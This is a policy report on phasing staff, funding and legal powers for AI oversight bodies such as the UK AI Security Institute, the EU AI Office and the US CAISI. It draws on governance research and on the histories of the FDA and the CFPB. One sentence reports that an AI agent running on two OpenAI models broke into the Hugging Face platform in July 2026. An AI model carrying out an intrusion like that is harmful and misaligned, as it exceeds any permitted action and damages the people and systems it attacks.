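# Building government AI oversight bodies in phases: staff, money and legal powers

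## What does it mean to build a technical agency in phases?

A technical agency is a public body whose decisions depend on specialist scientific or engineering judgement, such as a medicines regulator or an air accident investigator. Some of these agencies can enforce rules, and others can only advise. Building one in phases means giving it expert staff, money and legal powers in some order over several years, rather than all at once. Governments now have to choose an order for the bodies that oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the United Kingdom and the European Union are building theirs in opposite orders.

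The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI models, often before their release. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release if the tests go badly.

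The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate these companies and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Just before that date, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said about 35 worked on enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Lawfare).

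The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models under agreements companies are free to refuse. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* because an executive order renamed AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) describes the order's effects at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Most writing about the centre uses the older name.

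### Capacity, authority and credibility

Capacity is the staff, money, tools, access and procedures that let an agency carry out a duty to a given standard and on time. It can only be judged against a particular duty. A hundred engineers may be enough to test a handful of models a year but of little help in defending a fine in court. Authority is the legal power to demand information, test, approve, order or punish. Credibility is the belief among companies, courts, politicians and the public that the agency's judgements are competent and fair.

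An agency's staff, money and legal powers can grow separately, and people who assess regulators increasingly treat them that way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme for national policies, rates an oversight body's independence and legal authority on one scale and its funding, staffing and expertise on another, so a country can score well on either and badly on the other.

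The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, is the usual example of an agency with credibility but no authority. It cannot write or enforce rules. Yet after fifty years, it reported that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of its 14,522 safety recommendations, in a statement quoted in FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*. That is the board's own figure, and it doesn't show how long recipients took to act. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes recommendations that went unadopted for years, and some critical ones that were never adopted, while further deadly accidents occurred. Credibility can persuade many recipients to act, but they can still refuse, and those refusals may involve the recommendations that matter most.

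Capacity and authority both affect a regulator's credibility. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, may lose trust if their staff cannot understand those systems. Soares reported that the groups that wrote to the Commission before August 2026 believe the regime's credibility depends on the Commission actually using penalties where appropriate.

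An agency can also lose credibility without losing its experts. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described CAISI as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. These problems make the centre's tests harder for outsiders to rely on, though they don't make the tests less accurate.

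### The ladder of duties

Technical agencies take on a fairly standard set of duties. Roughly from easiest to hardest, these are gathering information, measuring and testing, writing standards, inspecting, approving products, and issuing orders or penalties.

Gathering information is the cheapest task for a new agency. A small staff of analysts can decide what to ask, then collect and read the answers. The reporting companies or departments supply the evidence, so the legal work is mostly defining who must report what and protecting trade secrets. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance that draws on North Carolina, compares two measures a state might take. An inventory of the AI systems in government use fits an existing office and its reporting routine, while a complaint process with authority behind it needs new staff and legal standing. One interviewee said that officials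 had paced some commitments to match the available capacity. The study also gives another reason why the inventory came first, which is that the governor's side could create it alone, while public enforcement needed the legislature. The order in which an agency takes on duties therefore depends on who can legislate as well as on what its staff can manage.

An agency needs legal powers even to get information from companies that would rather not share it. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In the EU, a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

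Measuring and testing requires different staff, namely engineers and scientists who can design a test, run it, and tell a real ability from a quirk of the test. They need computing power and access to the model. As long as companies cooperate, the agency can work through contracts and needs few legal powers. CAISI works this way. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Hiring is difficult because few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes, and in Europe the Commission and the member states are competing for the same specialists.

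A standard turns one agency's test into one that others can use and laws can cite. Its drafters need to understand both the science and how companies will interpret the wording when money is at stake. The evidence has to hold across many models and laboratories, and outsiders need a chance to object. In November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the amount a model adds to what a person could do without it. Loose wording does limited harm in voluntary guidance, but it can make binding rules useless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed US framework, argues that whether anything is enforceable depends on defining the terms precisely.

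Inspectors check what a company does against what a rule requires. In EU countries, market surveillance authorities do this for AI systems already on sale. They can request documents, evaluate systems and, if needed, impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An inspector's evidence must withstand the company's objections, so technical skill is no longer enough. Staff also have to keep careful records, handle confidential material lawfully and know the limits of their powers. A small agency can manage this work because it can inspect a sample and start with the riskiest firms.

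An agency that approves products loses that choice, because it must decide on every product before anyone can use it, usually against a deadline. It must also settle in advance how much evidence is enough. An understaffed inspectorate misses problems, but an understaffed approval office either holds up a whole industry or approves products without proper scrutiny. The US framework mentioned above leans toward letting products through. It would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

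The powers to issue orders and impose penalties come last. The Commission can now fine a company, require it to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that could lose 3% of its turnover will hire its own experts and go to court. The agency then needs investigators and litigators as well as engineers, findings that withstand hostile questioning, and a defensible reason for choosing each penalty over a milder one.

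The ladder is a rule of thumb, and some upper duties are easier than lower ones. For example, fining a company for failing to file a form takes much less science than designing a valid test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The upper duties are usually hard because they depend on the lower ones. A penalty for unsafe practice requires an inspection, the inspection requires a standard, and the standard requires a measurement that works.

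### Three basic sequences

Sequencing is the order in which an agency receives staff, money and authority. The three basic options are to provide staff and money first, to pass a law now that grants authority at a later date, and to provide everything at once.

In the capacity-first approach, a government sets up an expert body, lets it learn by testing and advising, and adds powers later, if at all. The British institute is the best known of many cases. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed governments outside the United States and China, including the EU and the UK, and counted 31 bodies created or proposed specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. None of the AI safety institutes in the survey has enforcement powers. The count does not show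 whether these governments intend to add powers later.

The EU chose to put enforcement powers into law well before they took effect. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, some months before the AI Act entered into force. Developers of the most advanced models had to comply with their duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. These are commencement dates, the dates on which a legal duty or power takes effect. The European Commission says that in the year between them, the Office received information from companies, held technical discussions with them about compliance, and built the structures it needed for enforcement.

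A legislature can also use a readiness trigger, which ties the start to a condition, such as a finished standard or a certified level of staffing, instead of a date. The Commission proposed something close to this in November 2025, when it sought to delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until the supporting standards and assessment bodies were ready, but no later than December 2027.

Examples of AI bodies that gained legal powers and expert staff at the same time are harder to find. The nearest may be the United Arab Emirates' Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which dates from June 2026. Schwab and colleagues listed it among the bodies with enforcement powers at the end of July, but it is unclear how many experts it had by then. A body that receives everything at once on paper may still spend its first years hiring.

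### Planned phases and forced stages

All three sequences depend on a plan. In a planned phase, a law or budget sets the next step in advance, so the agency can hire for it. But agencies often grow in response to crises instead, when politicians give them new duties within weeks.

American AI policy in 2026 looks more like the crisis pattern. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Officials were reportedly considering pre-clearance of new models. The June order came after models such as Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious cybersecurity weaknesses. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects more of this. In the news site Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Bullock described long quiet spells that end when "some scary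 thing happens" and interest in enlarging CAISI suddenly grows.

When a plan sets dates in advance, an incident can happen before the regulator's powers take effect. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. The European Commission's power to fine model makers was still days away, and Soares quotes a European association of small technology firms complaining that Europe had responded with silence.

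### Authorisation and appropriation

The US Congress assigns an agency its tasks and funds it in separate steps, which can happen at different times. An authorisation is a statute that establishes an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It often also permits spending up to a stated amount, but it does not by itself provide the money, which comes from an appropriation, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress. Under House and Senate rules, the authorisation should come first, but these are the chambers' own rules, and Congress can appropriate money without an authorisation.

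CAISI has received funding without having a statute of its own. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Transformer puts the centre's total for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that no one could yet know how much the centre needed.

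Passing the bill would not by itself fund CAISI, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money. But a low authorised amount in the first law can hold down later budgets, because under House rules a member can object to any appropriation above that amount as unauthorised.

In the EU too, legal powers can come before funding is settled. When the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the 38 extra posts that the Commission had proposed for exercising them still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

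## Does it matter whether an agency gets expertise or legal power first?

The order matters if gaining either expertise or legal power makes the other easier or harder to get, or if an early failure does lasting damage. If a government could add staff and legal powers whenever it liked, the order would hardly matter. The EU AI Office, for example, could start enforcing with the people it had and hire the rest once the budget allowed. Scholars of poor countries and of American government have studied both ways the order could matter.

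### Tasks too heavy, too soon

The term "premature load bearing" comes from research on foreign aid. In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) asked why many poor states still fail to carry out their own policies after decades of reform. They argued that governments copy the form of institutions that work elsewhere without reproducing their function, which they called isomorphic mimicry. Premature load bearing occurs when governments then give these institutions tasks they cannot handle, and the resulting failures leave them weaker than before.

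Mimicry works because an organisation can win support either by getting results or by resembling a respected model. Where nobody checks the results, resemblance is easier. Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws, installed a modern information system and outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a standard assessment. But it averaged a B for its laws and formal systems and a C for how they worked in practice. Ministry officials complained that the new systems required management skills they lacked.

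Pritchett and colleagues explain how an overloaded organisation fails by separating its performance in ideal conditions from its ability to withstand stress. They define stress as the gap between what a rule requires of officials and what would serve their own interests. A high import tax with many exemptions creates much more stress than a low, uniform one, because importers will pay more to avoid it and outsiders can rarely prove that a customs officer has misclassified the goods. Pritchett and colleagues conjecture that past some level of stress officials suddenly stop following the rules altogether, but they do not fit this to data. The organisation may then regroup around another purpose, such as extracting money. They compare overloading an organisation to driving a heavy truck over a bridge's scaffolding, after which the builders have to start again.

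The damage is hard to repair because the obvious remedies don't reduce the load. A government can write a better policy, train the staff, set up a separate well-funded unit or spend more money, and still ask for more than the organisation can do. Pritchett and colleagues think that cutting the task down to the available capability might work, but observe that reformers find this unattractive. Building an agency in phases is one way to make the initial task smaller.

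They also estimated how long states take to become capable. No one had measured this consistently over long periods, so they worked backwards from recent ratings. They assumed that every country had Somalia's present level of capability, the lowest in the data, when it became independent. They then calculated:

annual progress = (country's score now − Somalia's score now) / years since independence

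years to reach Singapore's level = (Singapore's score now − country's score now) / annual progress

In 2008, Haiti scored 3.2 on a rating of government effectiveness that gave Somalia 1 and Singapore 10. Assuming it started at 1 when it became independent in 1804, it had gained 2.2 points in 204 years, and at that pace it would need more than 600 years to reach Singapore's score. The same calculation with three other ratings gives between 583 and 4,080 years. If Haiti instead improved as fast as the 20 fastest-improving countries did from 1998 to 2008, it would reach the level of the median developing country in about 14 years, and roughly that of Mexico or Thailand in 24.

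Pritchett and colleagues call the first set of figures "illustrative arithmetic". The ratings are subjective, and a one-point gain may be harder at one end of the scale than the other. The calculation is most useful as a check on plans that assume a weak organisation will become a strong one within a few years.

### Why politicians lose control of a weak agency

A weak agency is also harder for politicians to steer, according to Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*. A companion chapter, Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, sets out the argument as a game between a legislature, a president and a bureaucrat. Each has a preferred policy on a single line, which might run from lax to strict, and loses more the further the outcome is from that point. The legislature's preferred point is 0, the president's is P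 and the bureaucrat's is B. The game runs as follows:

1. The legislature either keeps the existing policy or passes a law that sets a permitted range of outcomes.
2. The president accepts or vetoes the law. A veto keeps the existing policy.
3. The bureaucrat attempts an action, *a*. The outcome is *a* − ω, where ω is a random error between −Ω and +Ω, and small errors are likelier than large ones.
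4. The outcome may not stand. With probability β it moves to the president's preferred point, for example through a presidential rule. With probability γ it moves to the legislature's, for example through oversight or a favourable court decision.
5. If the bureaucrat's outcome falls outside the permitted range, the bureaucrat gets caught with probability γ and pays a penalty, δ.

In this model, a low-capacity agency has a large Ω, and the variance of its errors is Ω²/6. The errors average zero, so the agency is unreliable but not biased. Its capacity may be low because the bureaucrat is incompetent, or because subordinates take bribes or fail to turn up.

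Unreliability makes new programmes less attractive to everyone, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. Suppose the legislature and the president want exactly the same policy and can get the bureaucrat to aim at it. They will still leave an existing policy alone unless its distance from their ideal is greater than

√[(1 − β − γ)Ω²/6]

For illustration, if β is 0.2, γ is 0.3 and Ω is 1, the politicians put up with any policy within about 0.29 of what they want. Raising Ω to 2 increases that distance to about 0.58.

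Low capacity also gives the bureaucrat less reason to obey, which is the compliance effect. Politicians see only the outcome, so they can't tell a deliberate breach from a mistake. A precise bureaucrat can avoid punishment by aiming inside the permitted range. An error-prone one may pay the penalty after an honest attempt to comply, or escape it after aiming outside the range. Because obedience offers less protection, the bureaucrat will give up less for it. When the expected penalty is small, no law can move the bureaucrat's action further from B than

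γδ / [2(1 − β − γ)Ω]

Doubling the size of the errors, Ω, halves that limit on the politicians' reach, however strictly they word the law. With the same β and γ and a penalty of 1, the limit falls from 0.3 when Ω is 1 to 0.15 when Ω is 2.

The detail in a statute may therefore have little effect if the office carrying it out is weak. Huber and McCarty expect politicians to write looser laws for weak agencies for this reason. They also conclude that politicians should prefer a capable bureaucrat to an incapable one, even when they disagree with the capable one's views.

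In their 2004 article, Huber and McCarty find that where capacity is low, politicians have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or other institutions that policy depends on, such as courts. The formula suggests one reason, which is that reducing Ω adds little control when Ω is large. In the same example, cutting Ω from 4 to 3 extends the politicians' reach by only 0.025, while cutting it from 2 to 1 extends it by 0.15. A stiffer penalty also adds less control when Ω is large. But reducing errors is valuable in itself, so politicians who care more about the agency working well than about steering it should have more incentive to reform it.

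Timing can also discourage reform. *Civil Service and Patronage in Bureaucracies* models politicians who benefit immediately from giving public jobs to their own people but benefit from a professional civil service only later, if at all.

The evidence for Huber and McCarty's model is thin. They point to the years after the US civil service reform of 1883. Before the reform, Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code in each two-year term. That number rose to around 340 over the next decade and to more than 1,300 by 1920, when merit rules covered 80% of federal workers. Huber and McCarty warn against taking this as hard evidence that capacity caused the extra legislation.

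### Earning autonomy through reputation

A capable agency may be able to do more without a new law. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's history of drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and one of the main limits on it. According to Huber and McCarty, Carpenter's earlier study of the Post Office and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior argued that agencies with a reputation for competence had more freedom to start programmes without explicit approval from Congress.

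*Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out Carpenter's four kinds of reputation. An agency's performative reputation depends on whether it gets its decisions right, and its technical reputation depends on whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so. Its procedural reputation depends on following the procedures that law and science call for. Its moral reputation depends on showing compassion to the people affected and staying free of improper influence. An agency can do well on one and badly on another. For example, CAISI's ties to the White House could harm its moral reputation without harming its technical one.

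An agency's reputation supports three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to require a company or researcher to do something. Gatekeeping power is control over which products reach the market, and conceptual power is influence over the terms and methods that other people use. A body without legal powers can still have a good deal of conceptual power, because companies may adopt its definition of a dangerous ability if its tests are good enough.

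This partly supports building capacity first. An institute can earn a technical reputation by publishing good tests, but to earn a performative reputation it must make decisions that turn out right or wrong. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said the public trusts the FDA because people believe it has kept them safe. It could hardly have earned that trust without the power to keep drugs off the market. According to a review in Jotwell, Carpenter also shows that the same drug safety crises contributed to both key laws and the agency's reputation, so its expertise and authority grew together.

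Skilled staff may create some of the demand for new powers. FDA officials "usually want authority when they think they can use it", Carpenter said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics FDA*. *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* found that agencies with more structural independence had more capacity to make policy. This finding fits Carpenter's theory, but it would also fit if independence came first and attracted good staff.

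### The case for powers first

In the Huber and McCarty model, an agency's capacity, Ω, is fixed before the game begins. People who want to grant an agency legal powers before it has expertise reject that assumption, because they believe that much of its capacity comes from having and using those powers.

Access to information is the best example for those who would grant legal powers first. Companies hold most of the evidence about their own products, and an agency that relies on their goodwill sees only what they choose to share. A legal power to demand documents gives its staff better material to learn from. Staff can develop other skills only by using their powers. Lawyers learn what evidence a court will accept by bringing cases, and inspectors learn where to look by carrying out inspections.

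Legal powers may also help an agency get money and recruits. If a legislature gives an agency a duty but refuses to fund it, the legislature must explain who will do the work. An engineer may prefer to work for a regulator that can stop a release based on test results than for one that can only write to the company. The evidence from AI bodies is mixed so far. The EU AI Office gained its powers before the money for extra posts, while the UK institute recruited well without legal powers.

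The political argument is stronger. Interest in new powers peaks after an incident and then fades, so a government that uses that moment only to hire experts may no longer have a majority for the powers by the time the experts are ready.

Companies can use the delay as well. The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", a line quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a page of graduate students' reading notes. Moe argued that interest groups fight over an agency's structure because it determines what the agency can do. If opponents cannot block a new agency, they bargain for one that will work badly, with divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal. In one of Moe's cases, the 1970 law behind the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, Congress put research in a different department and appeals in a separate commission.

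An agency's supporters add to the problem. They know their opponents will one day hold office, so they protect the agency with detailed rules that a successor can't easily undo. Those rules also make it harder for the agency to adapt. Wikisum's notes on Moe's 1990 follow-up call these two pressures political compromise and political uncertainty.

Politicians can also limit what a policy achieves by giving it to a weak agency. Foarta (2021) models a politician who chooses both a policy and the agency to implement it, knowing that some agencies are more capable than others.

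If Moe is right, opponents can easily block powers promised for "when the agency is ready" by keeping the budget small and then citing the small staff as a reason to wait. The Huber and McCarty trap makes this worse, because politicians gain little control from the first improvements to a weak agency and so have little reason to fund them. An agency that has to build capacity first could therefore never get its legal powers.

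An expert body without powers may also be easier to abolish. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, a study of how long US agencies last, mentions the Office of Technology Assessment among those that disappeared. That office advised Congress on science and technology but did not regulate anyone. This single case can't show that legal powers would have saved it.

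But Moe's argument also counts against legislating early. Opponents will bargain over the agency's structure whenever the legislature writes the law, and supporters may have to live with a bad design for years. Legislating early helps only if opponents are weaker now than they will be later. That is plausible for an industry growing quickly, though a serious accident could strengthen supporters instead.

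### How to tell which view is right

The two views lead to different expectations about real agencies.

| What to observe | Expected if capacity should come first | Expected if authority should come first |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that fails at a heavy duty early on | Staff leave and later work gets worse | The agency learns, hires and improves |
| Staff and budget after a grant of powers | Little change for years | Faster growth than in similar bodies without powers |
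| Companies' cooperation with a body that has no powers | It deepens as trust grows | It stops when a finding could cost them money |
| Expert bodies that start without powers | They gain powers as their reputation grows | They rarely gain powers, or gain weak ones |

These comparisons are easy to get wrong. A crisis can bring an agency both money and powers, so growth after a new law doesn't prove that the law caused it. A better test would compare two agencies that went through the same crisis when only one of them gained powers. Historians also tend to study agencies that survived, as Carpenter did in his 800-page book on the FDA, and are unlikely to write at such length about one that collapsed in its second year.

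The two sides may disagree less once they specify which powers they mean. The best arguments for granting legal power first apply to the power to demand information, which adds little work and helps staff learn. The danger of overloading an agency before it is ready is much greater with product approvals, because the agency cannot choose its cases. A government could grant the power to demand information early and hold back the power to approve products without contradicting either side.

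Several assumptions in the older work fit AI oversight badly. The estimates by Pritchett and colleagues describe whole states, including their schools, police and tax offices. A rich country that sets up one specialist office already has working courts and a reliable payroll, so building the office may take years rather than the generations a weak state needs. Its staff are also more likely to face pressure from short deadlines or job offers from the companies they inspect than from bribes. Mimicry is easier to imagine in a rich country, since a government can copy the name and organisation chart of another country's AI institute without giving its own institute access to any models.

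The Huber and McCarty model leaves out companies. It also assumes that politicians and bureaucrats know equally well which policies will produce the results they want, and that politicians can see the outcome. With AI, both groups may be unsure which tests predict harm, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether a decision was right. Politicians would then catch fewer breaches, which lowers γ and further weakens their control, even over a competent agency.

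In Carpenter's account, the FDA built its reputation over a century by judging drugs that stay the same after approval. AI models change within months, so an AI agency's technical reputation could go out of date much sooner.

Moe wrote about the United States, where a bill's supporters usually have to bargain for votes from people who dislike it. A British government with a majority makes fewer such bargains and can give an agency a cleaner design, but the next government can undo it just as easily.

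## How have earlier technical regulators been built in stages?

Four earlier agencies acquired their staff, money and legal powers in different orders. The FDA began as a government laboratory and gained the power to approve drugs a century later. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had a year to prepare after the law that created it passed and before most of its powers began. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, hired hundreds of people to enforce an online safety law before Parliament had passed it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags at American airports, started with 12 employees and had about a year to hire tens of thousands.

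### The FDA: from laboratory to gatekeeper

*FDA's Origin* (Swann) traces the US Food and Drug Administration to a single chemist at the Department of Agriculture in 1862. The department's chemists were investigating adulterated farm products by 1867 but could not stop their sale. The states controlled most food and drugs made in the country, and federal authority covered mainly imports.

Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist in 1883, used research to make the case for a federal law. His division published a ten-part study of food adulteration between 1887 and 1902. In its "poison squad" experiments, volunteers ate suspect additives to test the effects on their health. Wiley also united state chemists, food inspectors, women's clubs, doctors and pharmacists behind a bill, as honest manufacturers grew more worried about being undercut by cheats. Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict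 that good science earns an agency more power, but Wiley's division also had political allies.

Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused an outcry over meat-packing conditions. The Act turned a scientific bureau into a regulatory agency, according to the FDA, and set penalties for selling adulterated or misbranded goods. But companies did not need approval before selling a drug, and the government had little power to remove fraudulent ones, Wechsler explains in a trade-press history. The bureau's chemists had to find a bad product already on sale, analyse it and pass the evidence to prosecutors. The FDA's *Early Work of the Bureau of Chemistry Drug Lab* describes the drug division's four laboratories in those years, which covered drug inspection, synthetic products, essential oils and pharmacology.

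In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it a year later to ban such claims on labels (Agres, *100 Years*). In 1927 the department moved the bureau's non-regulatory research elsewhere, which left an agency devoted to enforcement.

FDA officials began campaigning for a stronger law early in the New Deal, and they and their allies were still promoting one in 1937, when a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an untested solvent that turned out to be poisonous. It killed 107 people by Agres's count, most of them children, according to the FDA. The disaster helped to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year.

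The 1938 Act required manufacturers to prove scientifically that a new drug was safe before they sold it, according to the National Library of Medicine. But the FDA did not have to approve the drug, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period. An overworked office could therefore let a drug through by doing nothing. CAISI's testing deadline in the proposed US framework has the same weakness.

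The thalidomide case shows how much depended on individual reviewers when a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, doubted the evidence and kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's explicit approval and to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

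Because new drugs now needed the FDA's positive approval, a shortage of reviewers kept them off the market. By the 1980s both drug companies and patients, including people with AIDS, were complaining about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency committed to review deadlines. Congress took this step because the agency's existing budget was too small to carry out quickly enough a duty created 30 years earlier, not because of a poisoning or scandal.

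User fees raised a new concern about the FDA's independence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, though drug review relies on them much more than food safety does. The FDA negotiates with industry every five years over how it will use the money, and it reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. The AI Now Institute argues that this weakens the agency and risks giving companies leverage over it. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so paying it doesn't secure a particular decision. Industry pressure is more likely to affect how fast the agency works and which tasks it puts first.

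The FDA had about 9,100 employees and a budget of $1.294 billion in 2001, according to Swann. By 2014 it had about 15,000 employees and $4.4 billion. Even with more money, the agency was struggling to keep up with its growing responsibilities at its centenary, according to Wechsler.

Congress chose each step in this sequence separately, without an overall plan, and the laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962 all followed a scandal or a disaster. The agency's long early period of scientific work gave it staff who could use new powers when Congress granted them. It also meant that Americans had no federal check on the safety of new drugs until more than a hundred people had died.

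### The CFPB: a fixed date and a missing director

Congress planned the CFPB's start in much more detail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting people who borrowed money or used banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 21 July 2010 moved most of that work to the new bureau and gave it powers that none of the seven had held.

The Treasury started preparing for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) before the law creating it passed. In May 2010 it commissioned a study of how other federal bodies had started up or merged, according to the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011). After the law passed, a team inside the Treasury built the bureau under Elizabeth Warren, then a special adviser to the Treasury Secretary.

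The CFPB's powers began at different times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority*. Some took effect at once, including the authority to identify staff to transfer from other agencies. Most of the powers inherited from those agencies took effect on a "designated transfer date". Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury Secretary had to pick a date between 180 days and 12 months after enactment, but could extend the limit to up to 18 months by telling Congress in writing that an orderly start was not feasible sooner. CFPB's *Designated Transfer Date* (2010), published that September, set the date as 21 July 2011, exactly a year after enactment, which gave staff ten months' notice.

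During that year the bureau issued no rules, took no binding enforcement action and supervised no companies. It hired people, found offices, collected information about financial products, and met banks and consumer groups. CFPB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2011) shows that the systems for hiring and paying people under the bureau's own legal authority only began working in February 2011, so it had just five months to hire this way before the transfer date.

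The inspectors general published their review six days before the start. The bureau had filled four of its six top divisional posts and 19 of the 35 posts below them. It had offered transfers to 349 employees of other agencies, and 172 had accepted. Its managers had reduced the opening workload to match. The new complaints centre would handle only credit card complaints at first and send others to the existing regulators. Examiners would keep their records on a system borrowed from the Office of Thrift Supervision, one of the seven older agencies, until the bureau built its own. The Treasury provided email and financial management. The inspectors general judged the plans appropriate but said success would depend partly on how well the bureau carried them out.

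By July 2011 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had nearly 500 employees, roughly half of them from other agencies. Six months later it had more than 750, including over 230 transfers, according to its *Semi-Annual Report of The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2012). The bureau drew its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings, so it did not have to wait for an annual appropriation. This funding was capped at a share of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses that would rise to 12%. The bureau expected to spend about $143 million in its first budget year and $329 million in the next. The GAO, which audits the US government, found no significant problems in the first year's accounts.

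On the transfer date, the bureau could start examining banks with more than $10 billion in assets and writing rules under 18 existing consumer laws. It could not yet use its new powers, such as supervising payday lenders and mortgage brokers, because it had no director and the Treasury Secretary could exercise only the inherited powers in a director's place. President Obama had nominated Richard Cordray as director three days earlier. In December, 53 senators voted to proceed with the nomination and 45 voted against, short of the 60 votes needed (Venable 2012, a law firm's timeline of the dispute).

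Opponents wanted Congress to change the bureau first, in part by putting a panel in charge instead of a single director, as Troutman's *Recess Appointment Triggers Full CFPB Powers* explains. Moe described this kind of bargaining over an agency's structure, but here it continued after the law had passed. Meanwhile, the bureau's team for supervising companies other than banks had been in place for months but was "unable to do much work", American Banker reported.

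Obama appointed Cordray director of the CFPB on 4 January 2012 without a Senate vote, using a power to fill posts during a Senate recess. The bureau launched its programme for supervising nonbank companies the next day. Republican senators replied that the law granted the new powers only once the Senate had confirmed a director (Orrick, *CFPB Launches Nonbank Supervision Program*, 2012). The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, and he then formally reaffirmed the earlier actions. A year later the Supreme Court ruled that three appointments Obama had made to another agency on the same day as Cordray's were invalid.

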